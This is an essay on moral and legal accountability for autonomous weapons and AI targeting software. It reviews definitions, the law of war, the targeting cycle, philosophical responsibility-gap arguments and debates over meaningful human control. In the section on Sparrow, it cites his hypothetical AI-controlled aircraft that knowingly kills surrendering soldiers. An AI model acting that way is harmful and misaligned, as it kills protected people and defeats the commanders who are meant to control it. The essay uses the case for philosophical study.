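# Accountability for decisions made by autonomous weapons, and whether recorded video can constrain military officers

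## Autonomous weapons, the people who decide, and what gets recorded

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Navies and armies have used such weapons for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles and shells. Newer attack drones can select and attack a wider range of targets, and armed forces also use software that searches surveillance data and recommends what or whom to strike. The United States is reorganising its forces around these tools. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants the new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027.

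When a strike of this sort kills the wrong person, who is accountable for a decision that a machine made, or that a person made on a machine's advice? One proposed remedy is to use the weapons' sensors to film strikes, so that the military can review the film and show it to the public. Recording might restrain officers before a strike, if they expect somebody to watch the film, or afterwards, if the film leads to an inquiry or a punishment, but it might not restrain them at all.

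### Weapons that choose, weapons that follow, and software that advises

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by whether an operator must select the targets. A weapon is autonomous if, after activation, it can select and engage targets with no further input from an operator. This includes weapons that a supervisor can override, which the directive calls "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, though its tracking, timing and final guidance may be automatic. Many writers call semi-autonomous weapons "human in the loop" and operator-supervised ones "human on the loop".

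The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, defines an autonomous weapon in nearly the same way. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains how such a weapon works. Sensors measure heat, shape, speed or a radar signal. Software or a fuse compares the reading with a stored "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, and a match triggers the strike. None of this requires artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts landmines as crude autonomous weapons, whereas the Pentagon's directive excludes mines. The ICRC (2026) has since restated its definition, which many governments share.

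Russia's V2U is a recent autonomous weapon. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming has cut the radio link. That account comes from Ukrainian intelligence, so it deserves some caution. An older example, Israel's Harpy, has been able to detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s.

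The American Switchblade 600, also a loitering munition, is semi-autonomous. In its earlier versions, an operator flew the drone, chose the target, and gave up control only for the final dive, when the guidance system could keep following the target even if the link dropped.

A decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks or checks targets for a person who then decides. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built to connect sensor feeds, weapons platforms and algorithms with the people who use them. A Palantir executive called Maven "instrumental" to the US war effort in Iran, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*.

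The same weapon can be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how it is used. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack, so in use it was semi-autonomous by choice. The category can also become unclear during an attack. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which the directive would allow as a "specific target group", but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then look for them one by one, it is unclear whether a person has still selected the targets and whether the commander who approved the attack would be liable for an unlawful strike. In June 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days, which gave it a chance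 to settle such cases.

According to the ICRC, armed forces generally use today's autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and nearly always with an operator watching who can intervene. Mines are a serious exception. Because most autonomous weapons are used in these limited ways, most of the evidence about blame and footage comes from strikes that people ordered, with or without the help of software.

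### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

International humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, contains three rules that bear on every attack, whatever the weapon.

Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may aim only at combatants and military objectives. A tank is a military objective by nature. A truck or a hotel is one only while it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Nobody may attack soldiers who are surrendering or who are too wounded or sick to fight.

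Under the proportionality rule, an attack is unlawful if the harm to civilians that the attacker expects but does not aim at would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The test applies to what was foreseeable before the strike. Film of dead civilians therefore does not prove a violation by itself. An investigator also needs to know what the commander expected and what information that expectation was based on.

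Precaution is a duty of constant care. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. They must also choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and give warning when circumstances permit. If they learn that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive, they must do whatever is feasible to cancel or pause the attack. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military considerations, which leaves officers considerable room to argue about what they could have checked.

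### Who does what in the targeting cycle

Armed forces apply these rules during a targeting cycle, which runs from setting objectives, through finding, checking and approving a target, to attacking it and assessing the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* divide the cycle into six phases, which in practice overlap and repeat. The Pentagon has since updated the American doctrine and expects AI to play a larger part in choosing targets, according to Life.ru's summary of Bloomberg reporting, *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026). Suppose the target is an air-defence radar on the edge of a town.

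Political leaders first set the aims of the war and the limits on force, and the commander then turns these into objectives and guidance for the staff. In a NATO operation, the alliance's political council also approves "target sets", which are broad groups of linked targets such as an air-defence network. The council does not normally choose individual targets, such as a single radar.

Intelligence analysts do that in the second phase. They study how the enemy's system works, identify the radar as a part worth hitting, and compile a folder on its location and function. Someone must then validate the target by confirming that it fits the commander's objectives and the law. In NATO, a board chaired by the commander does this, with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff. Legal advisers give advice at this and later stages, but the commander makes the decision.

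In the third phase, specialists match a weapon to the radar and estimate the damage to the houses nearby. In the American system, if concern about civilian harm passes a set threshold, the decision goes up to the Defense Secretary or the President. The Joint Chiefs of Staff added in 2018 that no "mechanistic or numeric process" could settle such decisions alone, which is relevant now that software produces more of the numbers.

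In the fourth phase, the commander approves the list of targets and the staff assign aircraft or artillery to them. In the fifth, the unit plans its mission and strikes. The operator, who may be a pilot or a drone crew, has to confirm during this phase that the object on the screen is the radar. In the sixth, analysts work out what the strike did.

This process applies to planned targets. For a target that turns up unexpectedly, the staff and crew run through a compressed sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), often within the current day's operations. A single armed surveillance aircraft can perform every step, with a much shorter approval process. A NATO commander who holds the power to approve may be able to delegate it further, so the person who gives approval may be fairly junior.

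The developer does most of the work before a strike, by building and testing the sensors, software and controls. So even an ordinary strike involves many people, and each can point to someone else's contribution.

### How autonomy moves decisions earlier

The crew of a piloted aircraft attacking a radar can look at the target seconds before firing. A Harpy-type weapon is instead launched by a person towards an area where the commander expects enemy radars to be. The weapon then carries out the find, fix, track, target and engage steps without human involvement. The ICRC says users of such weapons "do not choose, and likely will not know" which person or object will set off a strike.

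The ICRC holds that the legal judgement must be made when an autonomous weapon is activated, and that whoever activates it must be satisfied that every strike it could make, over the whole area and time it is active, will be lawful. This position is contested, because governments and lawyers disagree about when an "attack" begins. But it follows fairly directly from the premise that only humans can make these assessments, since no human is involved after activation.

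How difficult this is depends on the target. A weapon that responds to the sonar signature and shape of a particular military submarine will probably not hit a merchant ship, but one that responds to a kind of utility truck enemy soldiers have borrowed may well hit the same kind of truck full of fleeing families. The person who activates the weapon has to foresee that, and can mostly do so only by limiting where and for how long it runs. The duty to cancel an attack is also hard to meet, because with no operator watching, the machine must be able to abort on its own. The ICRC treats it as an open question how far a user may rely on such features.

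Commanders and developers therefore make more of the decision than they used to. Commanders set the area, time and permitted targets in advance. Developers write the target profile, perhaps years earlier, with no knowledge of the town where the weapon will be used.

With decision-support software, a person still approves each target at the end of the targeting cycle, but the program has already selected the few candidates, out of thousands, that the person will review. Some of the judgement behind the approval therefore moves into the analysts' phase of the cycle and the software's design.

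### Blame, liability and having to explain

Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame, which usually depends on what the person knew and could control. Legal liability concerns whether a court can impose a penalty or order compensation under an existing rule. Accountability means being obliged to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences.

Blame, legal liability and having to explain a decision often do not go together. A commander who relied on a credible but false intelligence report may deserve little blame and may have broken no law, yet still owe an inquiry a full explanation. An officer who knowingly approved an unlawful strike deserves blame and is liable in principle, but may never have to explain anything because nobody outside the unit hears of it. Recordings are most directly relevant to the second kind of case.

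The ICRC holds that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions to use force, but this does not identify which of the many people involved should answer for a decision. Some philosophers argue that autonomous weapons can create a responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm even though somebody would be to blame if a human had done the same thing.

### The records and who holds them

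The force that carries out a strike holds the footage and writes the first account of it. It keeps the video that its drones send to their crews and to headquarters, and normally also the weapon-camera video, which comes from the munition itself or from the aircraft that released it. Under the 2018 American doctrine, this video is used in the damage assessment. The unit that controls the weapon and intelligence units that can see the damage write reports, and a cell that the command designates collates them and makes the final assessment. A first report is due one to two hours after the information arrives, usually rests on a single source, and covers little more than whether the weapon hit. Analysts also assess harm to civilians, but they do so within a process meant to tell the commander whether the attack worked and whether to repeat it.

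Some helmet cameras belong to the unit and others to the soldier, so the recording may be on an official server or a private memory card. Bystanders' phones are the only common source of video recorded by people outside the military. They usually capture the explosion and its aftermath, but rarely any of what the attacker could see.

Autonomy also makes it less safe to assume that a weapon with sensors leaves a recording. A one-way drone that works under jamming may send nothing back, and the impact destroys whatever it stored.

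A decision log is a record of what the system proposed, what the people saw, and who approved what and when. Parts of one already exist in most headquarters, scattered across target folders, damage estimates, approved lists, orders and mission reports. Those papers may not show which candidates the software ranked lower, the confidence level of its rating, or how long the officer looked at the recommendation before accepting it. The military that runs the software would normally hold the log, perhaps along with the contractor that built the software. For an autonomous weapon, the log can matter more than the video because the last human decision is made at activation, possibly hours before the strike and far from anything the camera could film.

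## The argument that no one is responsible, and the replies

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias (2004), *The responsibility gap*, which used mostly peaceful examples. Matthias argued that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, so control passes from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

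Matthias argued that machines that learn break this arrangement. He imagined a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, along with how hard each stretch was, and uses them to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the rover was acting on experience it gathered on Mars. Some machines learn by trial and error while in use, so their programmers have to permit mistakes. Nobody can read off what a neural network has learned, so engineers can only test it and watch what it does. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which it would be unjust to blame anyone.

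In a footnote, he allows that a company may be responsible for selling a learning lift without warning buyers of its dangers, even if nobody is responsible for a particular malfunction. Most of the later replies build on this idea by locating responsibility in the decision to put the machine into use. His argument is strongest for machines that keep learning after release. Many autonomous weapons do not learn, and a manufacturer can freeze the software of others before launch, although a frozen neural network may still react unpredictably to a scene that nobody tested.

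### Sparrow's case against autonomous weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war and drew a stronger conclusion. He imagined an aircraft, controlled by an artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It knows they are surrendering and kills them deliberately, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when an artificial intelligence does it.

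Sparrow started from the premise that a war can be just only if someone is answerable for the deaths in it. He thought an army owes its enemies at least this much respect, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who killed the dead and why. He added the practical point that courts cannot deter war crimes if they have nobody to prosecute. He accepted that any war includes some fatal accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objected to weapons that typically cause such deaths, including anti-personnel mines.

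He then considered who could be held responsible, starting with the programmers. They are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong target, in which case whoever sends it into battle accepts that risk. A weapon that learns may also make choices its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compared blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

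Armed forces usually say that the commanding officer is responsible. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target, and Sparrow agreed that the same would hold for an autonomous weapon if "autonomous" meant only "somewhat unpredictable". But he thought that a more advanced weapon would choose its own targets, and that the officer's orders would influence the choice without determining it. He argued that punishing the officer becomes less fair as the machine gains more control over the choice.

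The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. An army could lock it up, damage it or destroy it, but Sparrow argued that this would be punishment only if the machine could suffer in a way that would leave people owing it recompense if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to die in place of a soldier would have no moral benefit.

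Sparrow concluded that deploying such weapons would be unethical because it is unfair either to the people they kill, if nobody answers for the deaths, or to the officer who has to answer for something outside their control. He compared the weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but not mature enough to be responsible themselves.

The argument covers fewer weapons than its title suggests. Sparrow wrote that existing systems were like other long-range weapons that may go astray, and the same is probably true of the Harpy and most of its successors. He expected human approval of each strike to avoid the problem until combat became too fast and enemies learned to jam the radio links. Russia's V2U drone seems to fit that prediction. He also noticed that a version of the problem remains when a pilot fires because a computer has labelled an aircraft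 hostile, so part of his argument applies to decision-support software.

Sparrow's argument is weakest in its treatment of the commander. When someone freely commits a crime, that can relieve others of responsibility because the criminal can bear it. Sparrow denied that the machine can bear any, so he needed another reason why its "choice" should relieve the officer. The officer's inability to predict that choice is not enough, because Sparrow had already conceded, with the artillery example, that unpredictability alone leaves the officer responsible.

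### Four gaps in one strike

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argued that Matthias and Sparrow had described only one of four gaps. To see how the gaps differ, suppose a brigade sends a loitering munition to hunt ammunition trucks along a stretch of road. A colonel approved the mission, a captain activated the weapon, and a contractor trained the software that recognises trucks. The munition destroys a lorry carrying a family away from the fighting.

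Culpability is blame for wrongdoing, which a good excuse can remove. The captain had a report that civilians had left. The colonel had test results showing the software was reliable. The contractor had never seen a picture of a lorry with mattresses tied to its roof. If all three excuses are good, no one is to blame, and there is a culpability gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci pointed out that large bureaucracies produced such gaps long before machine learning did. They worried that people who can count on an excuse will take less care, and that victims will be less likely to receive compensation.

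Moral accountability is the everyday duty to explain one's reasons to other people. A surviving relative or one of the captain's soldiers might ask why the munition hit that lorry. The captain can explain why she launched it, but not why the software took the lorry for an ammunition truck.

Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain themselves to a public forum, such as a parliament. A committee asks the defence minister about the strike, and the minister replies that the contractor's engineers decided how close a match had to be and that the code is a trade secret. The committee cannot easily question the engineers, who made part of the decision.

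Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote society's shared goals. In the months before the strike, the engineers worked to improve a detection score, and nobody in the company or the brigade thought it was their job to ask what the software would do with civilian lorries.

A recording would help most with public accountability. If the munition sent back video, the committee could see the lorry for itself instead of relying on the ministry's description. This works only if the committee can obtain the video and compel somebody to answer questions about it. A decision log would help with moral accountability, because it could show what the captain saw and what she knew about the software's limits. Neither record would explain why a neural network reacted as it did to that image.

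A recording can show that an apparent gap in culpability is not real. For example, the log might show that the captain dismissed a warning about civilian traffic after four seconds. But if everyone has a valid excuse, the recording will only confirm that nobody was to blame. A recording could also help with active responsibility if engineers and officers took more care because they expected a review. Philosophical argument cannot settle whether they would, because that is a question about behaviour.

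In *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate about lethal autonomous weapon systems, Oimann (2023) reported the lawyer Dan Saxon's view that the recording systems on autonomous drones may make it easier to establish individual criminal responsibility. She objected that tracing the causes of a harm shows who contributed to it, whereas the responsibility gap is about whom it would be fair to blame. She is right about the philosophical problem, but if wrongdoers often escape because nobody can prove what they knew, Saxon's point may matter more in practice.

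### Blaming those who deploy the weapon

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) used Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that operated in Uganda and neighbouring countries, abducted children and armed them. Simpson and Müller held that the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him were clearly responsible for the killings that followed. They argued that it is negligent to give a dangerous tool to someone who is not competent to use it, just as it is negligent to let a learner drive alone. Even if a child or a machine is nearly competent, the people who sent it have no excuse.

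Simpson and Müller did accept a smaller gap in responsibility, which they illustrated with the example of a bridge. Engineers must build a bridge to a required standard, or "tolerance level", such as carrying vehicles of up to five tonnes. If the bridge collapses, the driver is responsible if a seven-tonne truck brought it down, and the engineer is responsible if he or she put too much sand in the concrete. But if it falls in a once-in-300-years flood that it wasn't required to withstand, there may be no one to blame. Simpson and Müller thought weapons could fail in the same way. For them, the moral question was whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, and they wanted governments to regulate its design and manufacture.

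Johannes Himmelreich gave a similar answer in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019). He rejected the premise that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm, and argued that being in command can itself make a superior responsible.

This reply works for the lorry if somebody should have foreseen that the software would confuse military and civilian vehicles. It works less well for Sparrow's surrendering soldiers. A commander who sends out a poorly understood weapon deserves blame for taking a reckless gamble, but has not decided to massacre prisoners. Something like Sparrow's gap remains, because the commander's fault does not match the harm that followed. Criminal law has a related difficulty, because the most serious war crimes require a guilty state of mind.

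The bridge comparison also obscures who bears the risk in war. Drivers benefit from the bridge and can read the sign with the weight limit. With a munition, the army benefits and sets the acceptable error rate, while the family in the lorry bears a risk it never agreed to. Simpson and Müller's demand for fairness is meant to address this, but its effect depends on how well the regulator enforces it.

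They observed that one patient's bad reaction to a malaria drug does not show whether the drug is acceptably safe, because that depends on how many others took it without harm. Similarly, a film of one bad strike does not show whether a weapon makes more mistakes than it should. To find that out, an investigator also needs records of the strikes that went well.

### Sharing responsibility, or assigning it

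Others spread the responsibility more widely. Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, denied that there is a moral gap but allowed that there may be a legal one. In Miller's view, politicians and commanders are morally responsible for the unjust harm a weapon causes if they used it when they knew, or should have known, that it was unpredictable. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also answered Sparrow by placing responsibility in the military chain of command.

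Miller's example is a drone strike on a man laying a roadside bomb. A soldier reports him, analysts study the video, the crew's commander gives the order, and an operator fires. They act together, so they are jointly responsible for the killing. Armed forces can also assign duties to each job in advance and discipline anyone who neglects them.

The example makes the argument look easier than it is, because everyone in it is working on the same strike, with the target on a screen, and the crew's judgement is correct. An engineer who trained a truck detector three years earlier did not take part in the strike in that way. Oimann's survey contains a stronger objection, that different responsibilities can exist side by side without replacing one another. A rifle maker is responsible for making the rifle safe, but that does not settle who is responsible for shooting it. Likewise, the engineers'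 design duties do not show that anyone is to blame for the strike. Miller's argument is stronger for the people who chose to use the weapon, and there it is close to Simpson and Müller's.

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter published by a US military studies centre, Filler (2026) argued that any accountability gap results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice and is not inherent in the technology. He compared military AI to a "moral car wash", because leaders can pass a decision through enough software and scores to stop feeling that it was theirs. His model of responsibility is the captain of a US Navy ship, who is responsible for a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin when it happened. In his view, commanders who cannot explain when a system is reliable have not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it.

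Matthias now sounds closer to this view than he did in 2004. In 2023 he told The Irish Times that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

Filler shows that an armed force can always name in advance an officer who must explain what happened and may lose their post over it. This would close much of the public accountability gap but not the culpability gap, because a navy can relieve a captain of command without thinking she did anything wicked. Sparrow had already considered making the officer answerable and thought it unfair, but removing someone from command is much easier to justify than imprisoning them. If an institution chooses not to name anyone, the families of the dead still face an accountability gap, no matter whose fault the gap is.

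There are two ways to make the named officer's position fairer. The first, proposed in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015), is for an officer to agree beforehand to answer for whatever the machine does, in exchange for a prestigious rank. The agreement would be enough to make the officer answerable even if nothing else connected them to the harm. This provides someone to hold responsible, but it looks a lot like hiring a scapegoat.

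Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, gave a better reason for singling somebody out. They argued that whoever sets an AI system's limits should have to answer for what it does, regardless of fault, because that person could have taken precautions. Their main example is an AI office assistant that handles email, but the idea suits a weapon whose user sets its limits before launch. The captain would have to give an explanation, but she would not be presumed to deserve punishment. A decision log would help, since it would record the limits she set.

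Filler also thought such logs could improve accountability, but he warned against confusing logs with accountability itself. A log is evidence about a decision, and someone still has to use it to hold people accountable.

### The wish to punish somebody

Even a well-designed system for assigning responsibility may leave people unsatisfied. The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2016 that robots would create a "retribution gap". When something terrible happens, people want a culprit punished, but the robot cannot be a proper target, and perhaps none of the humans involved did anything bad enough to deserve punishment. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses the military version as the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci noted, Danaher worried that people would look for a scapegoat.

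The replies about deployment and shared responsibility do not remove this danger, since they mostly establish negligence, recklessness or small shares of fault, and angry people may want more than that. An officer who is held accountable regardless of fault could even become the scapegoat. Video might make this worse, because film of the burning lorry would increase the demand for punishment. If the captain's is the only name the public knows, she may get the blame that belongs to the officials who bought the weapon. Surveys can measure whom people actually blame.

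Danaher also looked for legal remedies. In *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, an article for the technology ethics institute IEET, he reviewed doctrines that the legal scholar Neha Jain had collected. Oimann reported Danaher's later view that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap and leave it open.

### An impossibility theorem

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) tried to express the problem mathematically. They represented people and AI systems as points in a network, with an arrow wherever one influences another. Their theorem applies to networks with a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one AI system. For example, a doctor corrects a diagnostic program, which then adjusts its next recommendation to the doctor.

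They divided responsibility for each type of outcome into shares, and required the division to satisfy four axioms:

- Attributability: anyone with a share must have made a causal difference to the outcome.
- Foreseeability: nobody's share may exceed the probability that they could have assigned to the outcome, given their own action and what they knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share must reach some minimum size.
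- Completeness: the shares must add up to 100%.

Next they measured autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the proportion of a machine's actions that fall outside what its human supervisor would approve. The other is the proportion of the machine's beliefs that the supervisor's own beliefs do not reveal. Call the lowest result for any machine in the loop A. Tibebu and Shemtaga argued that for some outcomes of the loop, no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − A. In a loop with n members, the shares can then add up to at most n(1 − A). Since they must add up to 1, a complete division is possible only if

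A ≤ 1 − 1/n.

In a loop of three, the limit is about 0.67. If A is 0.7, the three shares come to at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Audits after the event do not help, because they do not change what anyone could have foreseen. Greater transparency helps only by making the machine less autonomous in the sense defined. Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran simulations on 3,000 artificial networks, but these tested only whether the model was internally consistent. Their worked examples come from a hospital, financial trading and government, and none is military.

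The cap on foresight is the weak step in the argument. People can confidently predict an outcome that is very likely anyway, even when they know nothing about the machine's private reasoning. A high value of A therefore does not guarantee that the outcome was hard to foresee, and the impossibility does not follow without that guarantee.

The axioms also fit a military chain of command badly. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon hits the wrong target once in every hundred launches. She could have given the wrongful strike a probability of only 1%, so the foreseeability axiom limits her share of the responsibility to 1%. Most people would instead hold her responsible because she knew the risk and accepted it. Holding Filler's sleeping captain responsible violates the same axiom. It may satisfy attributability, but only if training the crew and organising the watch count as causes of the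 collision.

Completeness treats responsibility as a fixed quantity. Oimann denied this, since one person's responsibility does not shrink when more people become involved. In a chain of command, the colonel can be fully responsible for approving a strike and the captain fully responsible for launching it. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves cited a civil law rule under which a court may hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of a harm. They also acknowledged that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. An army reasons in roughly this way when it accepts responsibility as an institution.

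Of the four axioms, non-vacuity suits an army best, since an army can always find somebody whose share of responsibility is more than trivial. But in the model, both machines and people can hold shares. A division could therefore satisfy all four axioms while giving most of the responsibility to software, which is the result Sparrow thought absurd.

Many weapons fall outside the theorem. A munition that never reports back after launch forms a one-way chain, and the theorem places no limit on autonomy in such chains. The theorem is more relevant to targeting software that adjusts its recommendations as analysts accept or reject them. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggested using records of past approvals and rejections to estimate how often a machine acts outside what its supervisor would approve. By that measure, software would appear to be well controlled even if officers approved every recommendation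 without reading it.

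## What meaningful human control is supposed to mean

"Meaningful human control" is the usual term for having enough control over the use of force to be answerable for it. An officer who approves every recommendation without reading it takes part in the decision but has no real control over it. Since 2013, campaigners, philosophers and soldiers have tried to say how much control is enough. They disagree about when a person must exercise it and what that person must know.

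### From a slogan to lists of conditions

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group that wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In March 2013 a defence minister promised the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". In *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, Article 36 (2013) replied that the promise meant little without more detail. The Ministry of Defence had written in 2011 that it would be "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports possible targets to one that fires at them using its own sensors, and that this could be legal. Since somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, a government could describe almost any weapon as under human control.

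Article 36 wanted meaningful control over "individual attacks" and listed three conditions for it. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why each target was suggested, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. An attack could include several targets, but control would stop being meaningful if the weapon went on to further attacks that each needed a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

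Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, expanded the list. (Moyes worked for Article 36.) They started from two cases that they expected nearly everyone to reject: a machine that uses force with no human control at all, and a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer indicates, without understanding why. From these they derived four elements:

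- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the place where it will operate.
- A person acts while that information is still current, and somebody or something can intervene in time.
- People are accountable to a certain standard.

Roff and Moyes defined the third element, timely intervention, loosely. The intervention could come from another machine, and "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. But they required control at the tactical level, where someone makes a legal judgement about a particular attack, so approving a campaign does not give a general control over the attacks in it.

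The fourth element makes accountability part of control. By this definition, an army that never investigates its strikes would have weaker control over its weapons, even if every weapon worked perfectly. Roff and Moyes reasoned, without offering evidence, that people who expect consequences will keep to the expected standard. The hope behind filming strikes is the same.

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) looked at how people control existing weapons. They proposed that meaningful human control has three components. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Third, engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the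 armed force has trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

To show what this rules out, they described a person in a room who presses a button every time a light bulb comes on. If each press fires a weapon, a human fires it but has no meaningful control. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range also relies entirely on sensors and computers, but uses the readings to judge whether the shot is lawful and sensible.

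Horowitz and Scharre thought some campaigners had set an impossible standard. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners, had demanded "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that soldiers have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can recall a rock once it is thrown. They also noted that at least 30 countries had defensive systems that could shoot down incoming missiles without a person approving each shot.

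This is a good objection to a standard that would outlaw the sling. But it assumes that present practice is acceptable, which Roff and Moyes treated as an open question. The comparison with the pilot also leaves out the main difference, which is that the pilot picked the aircraft the missile goes after. In a statement to governments a month later, CNAS (2015) declined to say whether meaningful human control was a useful or necessary concept.

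### Tracking and tracing

These lists mention control without explaining what it is. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tries to supply a theory. It draws on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision-making process that responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic person who sees somebody in need across the street but cannot make himself go outside fails the first condition. A brainwashed person may meet the first but fails the second, because the reasons he responds to are somebody else's. The paper treats a weapon as part of the process by which a commander acts, and adapts both conditions to it.

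They called the first condition tracking. The whole system, meaning the people and procedures as well as the machine, must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the facts that bear on them. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and concerns what would happen if the facts were different. Suppose the commander needs to know whether there are children at the target. The system must register children if, and only if, they are there. If their presence gives the commander a reason to hold fire, the system must hold fire.

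A machine can give correct answers without tracking anything relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven described an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on new photographs, but only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A target recogniser could have the same fault and still pass every test its makers devised.

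Tracking does not require the reasons to be good. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot obey the law of war and uses it for an unlawful attack, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say she has meaningful control and is guilty, because the weapon does what she wants for the reasons she has. The condition depends heavily on whose reasons count as "relevant", and they admit that people could accept the definition and still disagree about whether a given weapon meets it. An investigator would have to decide whose reasons count before looking at any evidence.

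The second condition, tracing, requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person who designed, programmed, deployed or operated the system. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and its possible effects. They must also understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects. Nobody has to be in control at the moment of the strike, provided somebody was earlier. The model is a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive carefully when he crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink beforehand.

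Tracing can fail even when everyone means well, because one person has to meet both halves of the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagined programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility for its use but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Neither group meets both halves, which leaves a responsibility gap. Naming an officer who must answer for the weapon, as Filler proposed, would not close the gap unless that officer also knew enough about the weapon.

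Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cited Dan Saxon's list of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous drone. It includes the weapon's accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that place, how closely someone must supervise it, whether the staff can switch it off immediately, whether the enemy could take it over, and how well trained the operators are. They doubted that commanders would manage all this just because a procedure required it.

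### One munition over one area

Suppose a captain sends a loitering munition over four square kilometres of farmland for 20 minutes, with instructions to attack any air-defence radar that is transmitting. A surveillance drone searched the fields an hour ago and found no civilians. The munition cannot recognise a civilian, but the system as a whole tracks the captain's reasons fairly well, because the radar signal reliably indicates a lawful target and the drone has already checked for civilians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this kind of arrangement when they write that a self-driving car that cannot deal with cyclists may still be under control if it has a lane to itself. The tracing condition is also met if the captain has trained with the munition, knows that it ignores bystanders, and knows that people will hold her responsible for whatever it hits.

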